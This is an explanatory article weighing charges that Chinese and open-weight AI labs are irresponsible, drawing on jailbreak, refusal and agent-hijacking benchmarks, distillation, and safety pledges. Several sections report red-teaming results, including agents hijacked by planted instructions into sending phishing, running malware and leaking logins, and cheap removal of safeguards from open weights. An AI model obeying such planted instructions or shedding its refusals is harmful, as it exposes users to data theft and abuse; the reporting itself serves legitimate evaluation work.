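# Framing open-weight and Chinese challenger labs as irresponsible AI developers

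## The labs, the terms and the four charges

Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, American officials, executives of rival companies and some AI safety researchers have described Chinese AI developers as irresponsible. They have often said the same of developers anywhere who publish their models for others to download. Critics say this description shields the leading American companies from cheaper competition and from questions about their own conduct. The dispute also affects policy. In 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and two committees of the House of Representatives cautioned American businesses against building on Chinese models.

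Critics who call a lab irresponsible may mean that its model helps users do dangerous things, that the lab released the model in a way nobody can reverse, that it copied the model from a competitor, or that it answers to the Chinese government. Each charge requires different evidence, and a lab can be guilty of one without being guilty of the others.

### Open-weight and closed models

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Software converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts what text should come next. In training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little, over enormous amounts of text, until the predictions become good. Everything the model can do after training, from translating a letter to finding a security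 flaw in a bank's software, depends on the final weights, so a file containing them is, for practical purposes, the model.

A model's tendency to refuse is also stored in its weights. After the main training, a developer usually trains the model further on examples of declining dangerous requests. This changes the weights so that the model declines similar requests. The method works imperfectly, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

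The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer or a partner company controls. Customers send text through an app or a programming interface and get text back. The developer can therefore add further safeguards outside the model, such as screening requests and answers, watching accounts for signs of abuse, and closing abusive accounts. If somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer may be able to block it for every customer within a day.

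*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Many people reserve the stricter term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, which few developers provide. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's screening or account checks. The model keeps its trained refusals, but a technically able user can train them away. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

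Many users want this independence. A firm that runs a model itself can keep customer data on its own machines and adapt the model to its own work. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, users adopted DeepSeek's early models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even where better models existed.

Many developers offer the same model both as an online service and as downloadable weights, and the difference matters for the privacy complaints against Chinese companies. Someone who types into DeepSeek's app sends text to a company in Hangzhou, but a hospital that downloads the weights can run them on a computer with no internet connection, without sending data outside the hospital.

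### The companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the leading Western labs, make the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They keep the weights of their most capable models private. Those models are at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Two other American companies are xAI, now part of SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, and Meta, which released its Llama models with open weights. Many Chinese labs began by building on Llama.

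A challenger lab competes with the leaders from behind. Most of those in this dispute are Chinese, and four names recur:

- DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou that the wider American public first heard of through R1.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also in Beijing, makes the GLM models. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, records that researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. It is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to it.
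- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 they overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

These companies differ widely in size and method. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have limited computing power, and each puts most of its effort into a single flagship model. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole range of models. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organizations that publish powerful models.

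Western companies publish weights too. Mistral, a French company, is the best-known European example, and OpenAI released an open-weight family called gpt-oss in 2025. But in a ranking of open models by users' votes on December 4, 2025, 22 Chinese models placed above gpt-oss-120b, the highest-ranked American one, and the only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 was from Mistral. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings, but the margin is wide. By then, the categories "open-weight" and "Chinese" overlapped so heavily that a complaint about one could easily be mistaken for a complaint about the other.

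### From R1 to the House report

DeepSeek's R1 model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Its capability and low cost alarmed investors in January 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. DeepSeek was then a fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability some months after frontier labs do.

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China reported that within a day K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched leaderboard for one kind of programming, a first for a Chinese model. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. In a Chinese-language statement, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot invited everyone to download the model, use it in research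 and build it into products, with a license governing other uses.

On October 20, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published an order, in force since July, that told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them (EconoTimes, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products*, 2026). On November 20, two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool as the companies the committees examined.

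### Four charges inside one word

A competitor made the complaint about weak safeguards early on. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview of February 5, 2025, Schneider (2025) asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that a person could not find on Google or easily find in a textbook. He said DeepSeek's model had done about the worst of any that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information." He added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," but he thought they might become so later that year or the next, and he urged DeepSeek to take the risk seriously.

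That remark is evidence that DeepSeek's model lacked a safeguard, though it comes from a rival who gave no figures. Amodei did not present it as evidence that the model could have helped anyone build a weapon, and it does not support that claim.

"Weak" can also mean more than one thing. In *ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in education, Chinese models declined harmful requests far more often than American ones, but several of them held up much worse when testers tried to trick them. A company and its critics could both fairly cite these results.

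The complaint about irreversible release developed more slowly. In the same interview, Amodei told Schneider that people overrated the difference between open and closed models, and that what mattered was how powerful a model was. He recalled telling the Senate in 2023 that "open weights models are fine up to some certain scale." He did not want China to steal a powerful model, and he added, "I also don't want it given to the Chinese by being released." By November 2026, American legislators were worrying about capability coming out of China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from a Z.ai model "for a few thousand dollars in compute," because its weights were public.

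Copying usually means distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but they object when a competitor does it to their models in breach of their terms of service. Reports that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models were already circulating when Amodei spoke, and he said he had not looked at the evidence closely enough to judge them.

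OpenAI was blunter in the proposals for a national AI plan that it sent to the White House on March 13, 2025. OpenAI (2025) complained that DeepSeek's models would readily explain to a user how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property, and in the same sentence wrote that the Chinese Communist Party regards violations of American intellectual property rights as "a feature, not a flaw." This move from a model's missing refusals to the Party's view of property gives some idea of how easily the charges get mixed together.

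The best argument that copying is reckless, rather than only harmful to a competitor, is that a copier may acquire a dangerous ability without doing the work that made it safe. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) provides some technical support for this. It found that one kind of distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers without getting corrections on its own attempts, cut a score for resistance to attack from 56.9 to 2.6. This would apply no matter who owned the stronger model, including when a company distills its own.

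In a short passage of its March 2025 submission, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of answering to the Chinese state. It compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, and warned that DeepSeek "could be compelled by the CCP to manipulate its models to cause harm." It called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. The concern about data applies to people who use DeepSeek's own service and largely disappears for a firm that runs the weights itself. The concern about manipulation still applies to such a firm, because the weights it downloads would contain any hidden fault.

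Anthropic, the other main corporate accuser, answered the same government request with a somewhat different charge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, OpenAI's submission emphasized state control and Anthropic's emphasized security dangers.

OpenAI asked for less than people later attributed to it. Its list of possible security rules for data centers in friendly countries included a ban on Chinese-made equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks." SiliconANGLE (2025) reported more broadly, under the subheading "If you can't beat them, ban them?", that the company wanted the government to consider banning Chinese models. OpenAI did not object to open weights as such, and called the choice between open and closed models a false one.

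By the time of the House report, the four charges were being made together. In its foreword, the chairmen describe powerful hacking abilities that Chinese developers give away, safeguards that a buyer with a modest budget can remove, "stolen intelligence," and developers who increasingly "answer to Beijing." They also worry that cheap Chinese models will make American firms dependent and then become expensive. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) leads with that point. It may be a good reason for a government to act, but it is a complaint about trade strategy, and a company can price low to win customers without being careless.

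### Four cases that pull the charges apart

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the simplest test of whether the objection is to releasing weights, because the Chinese government has no power over OpenAI. As with Kimi K3, the developer cannot recall the model, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its refusals. If releasing weights is reckless in itself, OpenAI was reckless. It is reasonable to reply that gpt-oss fell well short of the frontier and so put little at risk, but that defense rests on capability, so it applies equally to a Chinese model of the same strength.

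If the Chinese military trained a model and kept it secret, the Chinese state would control that model more completely than it could control any company's product. But there would be no release to regret, and a lack of refusals would not endanger users among the public, because the public could not use the model. An American ban on downloading Chinese weights would not affect it. For anyone who mainly fears Chinese state power, the openly published models may be the less worrying part of Chinese AI, since outsiders can at least examine them.

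Some closed American models also have weak safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated that finding a jailbreak that worked on most dangerous requests in at least one field cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for the Anthropic and OpenAI models tested. Google is a leading Western lab, so this charge does not apply only to challengers. Because neither xAI nor Google had published the weights of these models, both could still fix the fault.

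The reverse case would be a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of a model with strong refusals. Chinese developers can train such refusals. Their models scored between 94.7% and 99.7% on the refusal tests in *ELBench*, compared with 39.5% to 50.4% for the American models. A developer that published the weights of such a model would have a good answer to the complaint that the model complies with dangerous requests, at least when users ask plainly. But the scores would apply to the model as published, and anyone with a copy could try to train the refusals out. The developer would still be fully exposed to the charge of irreversible release.

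A critic of the challengers can fairly answer that the charges matter more in combination than alone. A developer can fix poor safeguards on a closed model, but on an open model they last as long as somebody keeps a copy. A developer with two of the faults may therefore be much more than twice as dangerous as a developer with one, though the critic still has to show that a particular developer has both.

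### The accusation and the counter-accusation

In its full form, the accusation goes like this:

1. A developer acts irresponsibly when it exposes other people to serious harm that it could have avoided at reasonable cost.
2. Challenger labs release capable models with weaker safeguards than the leading Western labs use.
3. They publish the weights, so nobody can repair or recall every copy of a model that proves dangerous.
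4. They build these models partly by copying American ones, and so gain dangerous abilities before they have learned to manage them.
5. The Chinese companies among them must obey a government that could turn their models, or their users' data, against other countries.
6. Their models are close enough to the frontier for these faults to cause serious harm.
7. Therefore challenger labs act irresponsibly, more so than the leading Western labs, and governments are right to single them out.

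An accuser could be wrong about one or two of the specific charges and still have a case. The case depends more on the claim that these labs are close to the frontier, because if they are not, their faults are real but do little damage. Amodei did not make that claim in February 2025, when he said that current models were not yet dangerous. Kimi K3 has since made it much easier to assert.

The counter-accusation has a different shape:

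1. Leading American labs, and American developers of open-weight models, also do much of what critics condemn in the challengers.
2. Officials and rival companies treat that conduct more leniently when the developer is American.
3. The leading labs gain when governments or customers shun the challengers, and they have asked for policies with that effect.
4. This gain explains the leniency better than any difference in danger does.
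5. Therefore the label "irresponsible" mainly protects the companies already in front.

People made versions of this argument almost at once. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became known. For OpenAI, these included the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Its submission also asked for relief from state AI laws, on the ground that these are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.

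Those who suspect the companies' motives disagree about what the companies want. After Kimi K3's release, David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, blamed the pressure for new controls partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture," meaning rules that come to serve the firms they regulate. In *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, Axios interpreted his remark as a response to Anthropic, which had proposed letting the government block unsafe models. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes nearly the opposite argument, that companies and officials invoke the Chinese threat to escape regulation. The two explanations can't both be complete, though different companies may well want different things.

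Speaking of Western companies, Amodei told Schneider that if one developer looks much more responsible than the others, regulators have an incentive to go after the others. He meant this as a way for good practice to spread without a law, and it may well be one. But it also gives each company a reason to make its rivals look irresponsible.

An accuser's interest is a reason to check a claim independently, but it doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic was selling a competing product when its chief executive described DeepSeek's bioweapons result, and the result may still be accurate. Most of the claims about safeguards and copying can be checked. The two arguments conflict directly on one question, which is whether the challengers add enough danger to explain how differently governments and rivals treat them.

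## Whether the challengers' models have weaker safeguards

The charge of weak safeguards is the easiest of the four to test, because anyone with access to a model can send it harmful requests and count how many it answers. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results don't support either side's account very well. The groups also used the same name for different measurements.

### What a safeguard test measures

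The easiest test is to ask a model for something harmful in ordinary words and record whether it declines. The CTC at West Point, a terrorism research center at the US Military Academy, ran this kind of test on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It took one answer per prompt and used no follow-ups or tricks, so it treats its figures as a lower bound on what a persistent user could get.

A jailbreak test adds a jailbreak to the same sort of request. Most testers report the share of requests that the model then answers, but some report a robustness score instead, where higher is better.

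Agents, which are models that act for a user by reading email, browsing the web or running commands, can be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent will read, hoping to make it do something harmful, such as sending out the user's private data. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a hijacking is an attack on the user.

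Testers also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with the filters a company runs around it. A model with weak safeguards of its own can score well behind a good filter but would score badly if somebody downloaded it and ran it without the filter.

### CAISI's study of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's reputation for weak safeguards dates from the first days after R1's release. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the model and all of them worked.

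In the US government's study, published on September 30, 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, 13 of which measured performance. The safeguard results made the news. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

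These numbers are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1 was newer but no more secure, so it is hard to attribute the result to CAISI testing old models.

A more serious worry is that CAISI may have compared bare DeepSeek models with American models protected by company filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines. CAISI could have done this only with the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of the other American models private. The same article reported that, under public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of requests and the American models with 5 to 12%. If gpt-oss falls inside the American range, missing filters can't explain the gap, since gpt-oss had none either.

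DeepSeek did not fix the problem in its next generation. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with harmful requests in fields including biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. The model refused every request when asked plainly, but under jailbreaks it failed 98 to 100% of the time in every field. The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could add any filter, so the weakness in this case did not come from the weights being open.

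### The objection that the study was political

The developer Eric Hartford called CAISI's work "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes models with the refusals removed, so he has a stake too, but several of his points are good.

The study had an openly political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement opened with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick celebrating the result. He said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." No benchmark could establish the second claim. CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, and a model's resistance to jailbreaks doesn't depend on where its buyer lives. Others drew equally broad conclusions. One reaction in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over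 DeepSeek* (2025) was that the study confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert."

Hartford also complained that the study blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running the weights at home. He correctly pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware, which counts against citing the study as evidence of spying. But this doesn't affect the jailbreak or hijacking figures, which measure how a model responds to a request wherever it runs.

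Hartford's objection to private benchmarks is stronger. CAISI built some of its tests with partners and did not publish them, so outsiders can't reproduce the exact numbers. CAISI also found that DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, but nobody ran a matching test for American bias. On jailbreaking, however, the Cisco and Pennsylvania researchers had already found much the same as CAISI, and Struppek and colleagues later found it again on a newer model. Hartford himself accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak. He attributed this to DeepSeek having spent less on safety training, which comes close to conceding the charge of irresponsibility.

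Hartford was half right about the missing comparisons. He overlooked gpt-oss when he wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. But all four American models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and later tests suggest that including models from Google, xAI or Meta would have made the American side look considerably worse.

The 94% and 8% figures are therefore valid as a comparison between DeepSeek and two American companies. So is the 12-to-1 hijacking ratio, though outsiders have checked it less.

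### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's safeguards as mixed. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than the American ones.

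GLM-5.2 did well in hijacking tests. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried ever succeeded against it. When an automated system searched for new attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 did badly when testers asked it to act instead of answer. CAISI gave it ten tasks in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and it never refused. None of the tasks included a stated criminal purpose, and security professionals do this kind of work legitimately, so some developers might think refusing would be wrong. But criminals don't have to state their purpose, so a model that helps whenever nobody mentions a crime is easy to misuse.

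Kimi K3 gave a similar result two weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. The testers wanted to measure ability, so they switched off the American companies' filters for the comparison. The report is therefore good evidence that Kimi K3 lacked an effective safeguard against these tasks, but it provides no evidence about how the public versions of the American models would have behaved on them.

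The GLM-5.2 assessment has the opposite problem. For the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as the public gets them, and ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights with no filters added. This comparison is useful to a company that plans to host the model itself, since the downloaded weights come without filters. But the filters account for part of the American models' scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than Anthropic did. CAISI warned that tests on the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

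### Comparisons that cut across nationality

In the widest comparison, Deniz and colleagues in Qatar ran their aiXamine tests on more than 120 models, leaving any company filters in place. The table gives some of their scores out of 100, where higher is safer. "Plain safety" covers recognizing and declining harmful content when no jailbreak is used.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Jailbreak robustness | Plain safety |
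|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | Open | 99.5 | 85.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 91.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 90.2 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Open | 73.6 | 97.4 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Closed | 73.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | Closed | 70.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 51.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 51.4 | 97.5 |
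| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Open | 47.8 | 94.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 does badly here too, but it scored about the same as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and slightly better than Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen did better than Claude on jailbreaks but much worse on plain safety, the reverse of the pattern *ELBench* found for Chinese models. Each score in the jailbreak column is only a rough guide, because a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test differed by 47 points on average. A model that does well against one kind of attack may do much worse against another.

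Timm and colleagues' AI Security Leaderboard covers only closed American models, but it shows that safeguards differ widely among American companies. The testers counted the jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. Out of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 met that threshold against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose 500 combinations instead, the counts rose to 385 and 231. None met it against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in either test. Grok 4.5 fixed the weaknesses in biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 in the other fields.

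The largest body of evidence on hijacking comes from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate for attacks, at 8.5%, compared with 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's figure partly reflects tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, which Kimi K2 could not attempt, but Gemini would still have had the highest rate without them.

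The organizers then reran a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The rate for Google's models fell from 45% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% with Gemini 3 Pro.

Readers who distrust American testers can look at a Chinese ranking by researchers who work mostly at institutes in Beijing. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) placed Anthropic's Claude models first, with DeepSeek and GPT level with them or close behind, and found Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama less steady under jailbreaks. DeepSeek's high placing is hard to reconcile with the American results, but the ranking does not simply favor Chinese companies, since it puts an American one first.

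Anthropic's models do well in all of these tests, and OpenAI's recent models do well in nearly all of them. Below those two, companies from both countries are mixed together. The accusation that challengers have weaker safeguards than "the leading Western labs" is therefore mostly right if the phrase means Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has much less support if the phrase includes Google, which is a leading lab by most standards.

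### Open models against open models

The overlap between "Chinese" and "open-weight" muddies these comparisons too. The way around this is to compare open models with each other.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests each, first plainly and then under eleven kinds of jailbreak. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11% without jailbreaks to 19% with them. Google's Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them, while the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 3.3 percentage points. These results do not show the national pattern that CAISI found in 2025.

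The automated judge behind these results wrongly marked 38% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16% of the unsafe ones. A model may also do better under attack because it failed to understand the disguised request. The benchmark measures how much worse a model does under attack, so a model that already answers many undisguised harmful requests has less room to get worse.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the same model that failed almost every time in Struppek and colleagues' tests. Both results can be true, because Maple and colleagues averaged over many attacks and over subjects as mild as defamation and copyright, while Struppek and colleagues concentrated on a few attacks and the most dangerous subjects. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one attack that works, so Struppek and colleagues' results deserve more weight in judging the charge of recklessness.

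Rival developers have also published comparisons. In November 2026, the American company Reflection reported that its open-weight model, Beam, refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Reflection claims the highest refusal rate among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no rival beats on every measure. Because this is a company's account of its own product, it is weak evidence of an American lead in safeguards.

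Kimi K3 did well in a comparison run by another competitor. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models unconnected with Moonshot, despite the similar name. The largest of them refused directly harmful requests more reliably than Kimi K3 and did clearly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash under attack. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than that model in longer conversations, 0.975 to 0.970, and also did better on questions about hacking and privacy.

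Among open models, nationality predicts very little about the strength of safeguards, and the individual developer matters more. DeepSeek has the worst record of the Chinese companies on jailbreaks, and several testers have documented it. Blaming Alibaba or Moonshot for that record would be as wrong as blaming Anthropic for xAI's.

### Safeguards on the user's own hardware

All of these jailbreak scores come from tests of models with their refusals intact, but a user who runs open weights can remove those refusals. CAISI therefore treats its GLM-5.2 scores as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The scores for gpt-oss, Gemma, Llama and Beam are lower bounds for the same reason. The difference between Qwen's 99.5 and Llama's 47.8 matters little to a determined and technically able user.

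The scores still matter for people who don't have the skill or hardware to alter a model and who use it through an app. Many people who might ask for something dangerous are in this group, and a better-trained model does stop some of them. Open weights don't excuse a company that leaves its own service open to easy jailbreaks, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro.

Resistance to hijacking is different because the person running the model wants to keep it. A firm whose agent reads its email has no reason to strip out the training that makes the agent ignore planted instructions, so a model that scores well on hijacking tests should also resist hijacking on the firm's own servers. But public weights let attackers download the same model and practice on it in private for as long as they like before they send the first email.

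## What Chinese companies have promised and published about safety

A jailbreak test shows how a finished model behaves, but not whether the developer looked for dangers before release or what it would have done if it had found one. For that, outsiders depend mostly on what companies promise and publish, and people on both sides of the dispute tend to treat documents that prove different things as if they were the same. A signed pledge states what a company intends to do. In a risk framework, a company names in advance the dangers it will test for and the results that would make it hold a model back. A published test shows what the company found in one model. Compliance with the law shows that the company did what its government requires, which may have little to do with the dangers that concern its critics. The best-known Chinese companies have done a good deal of signing and complying,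 but they have published few tests of dangerous abilities and hardly any frameworks.

### The pledges of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and in extreme cases to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all." Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. Others may have been willing to sign. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies beforehand. By February 2025 more Chinese companies had joined, including MiniMax.

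China's AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a domestic version of the Seoul commitments in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* counts 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and says the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. It covers safety teams, rigorous model testing, protection of data and infrastructure, transparency and safety research, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

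The biggest difference between the two texts, and the one that matters most to critics, is that a Seoul signatory has to say in advance what would stop a release. The Chinese text asks companies to test reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and to assess "the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields," but it includes no condition for stopping a release. An expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, dismissed commitments of this kind as "generic."

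### Risk frameworks

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no risk frameworks of their own by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai broke a promise by not publishing one, because it had signed the Seoul pledge two years earlier. AI Frontiers had found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled that pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, reported that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable. In the next edition, the reviewers gave Z.ai an F on existential risk.

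Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments and has no framework, so this failure is not limited to Chinese companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Outsiders could detect these reversals only because the original promises were public, and they have no such record for a company that never published any.

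The most detailed Chinese framework, published in July 2025, comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. It covers hacking, biological threats, mass manipulation and loss of control, and separates "yellow lines," which serve as early warnings, from "red lines," which a model must not cross. It matches the Seoul commitments much more closely than anything in the industry pledge does. It shows that Chinese researchers take these dangers seriously, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba.

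### Tests published with the models

DeepSeek made its fullest safety disclosure in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The company rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher when R1 ran with DeepSeek's filtering system. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could get dangerous material out of R1 and that users could train away its protections. The comparison with GPT-4o is consistent with the aiXamine results, but DeepSeek mainly tested whether R1 would answer harmful requests and did not test whether the answers would help somebody build a weapon.

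The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of that second kind, called dangerous-capability evaluations, in the documents that came with each company's flagship model. It found nothing on biological, chemical or hacking risks for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of finding security flaws in real software. The score measures a dangerous ability, but the institute did not count it as a risk assessment. The institute also found nothing on these risks for Mistral Large 3.

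The contrast with the leading American companies is large. OpenAI's many tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 unpublished questions about virology, and the company also let the American and British government institutes test the model. Meta concluded that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, met the company's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and reported that its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders may doubt a company's assessment of its own product, but they can at least dispute these findings.

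The index does not cover Moonshot. For the companies it does cover, its evidence stops before the releases of the second half of 2026.

### What Chinese regulators check before release

Chinese companies face a compulsory review that most of their foreign competitors do not. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers a generative AI service to the public in China. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to the Future of Life Institute, penalties under China's AI and data laws can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or have app stores remove it.

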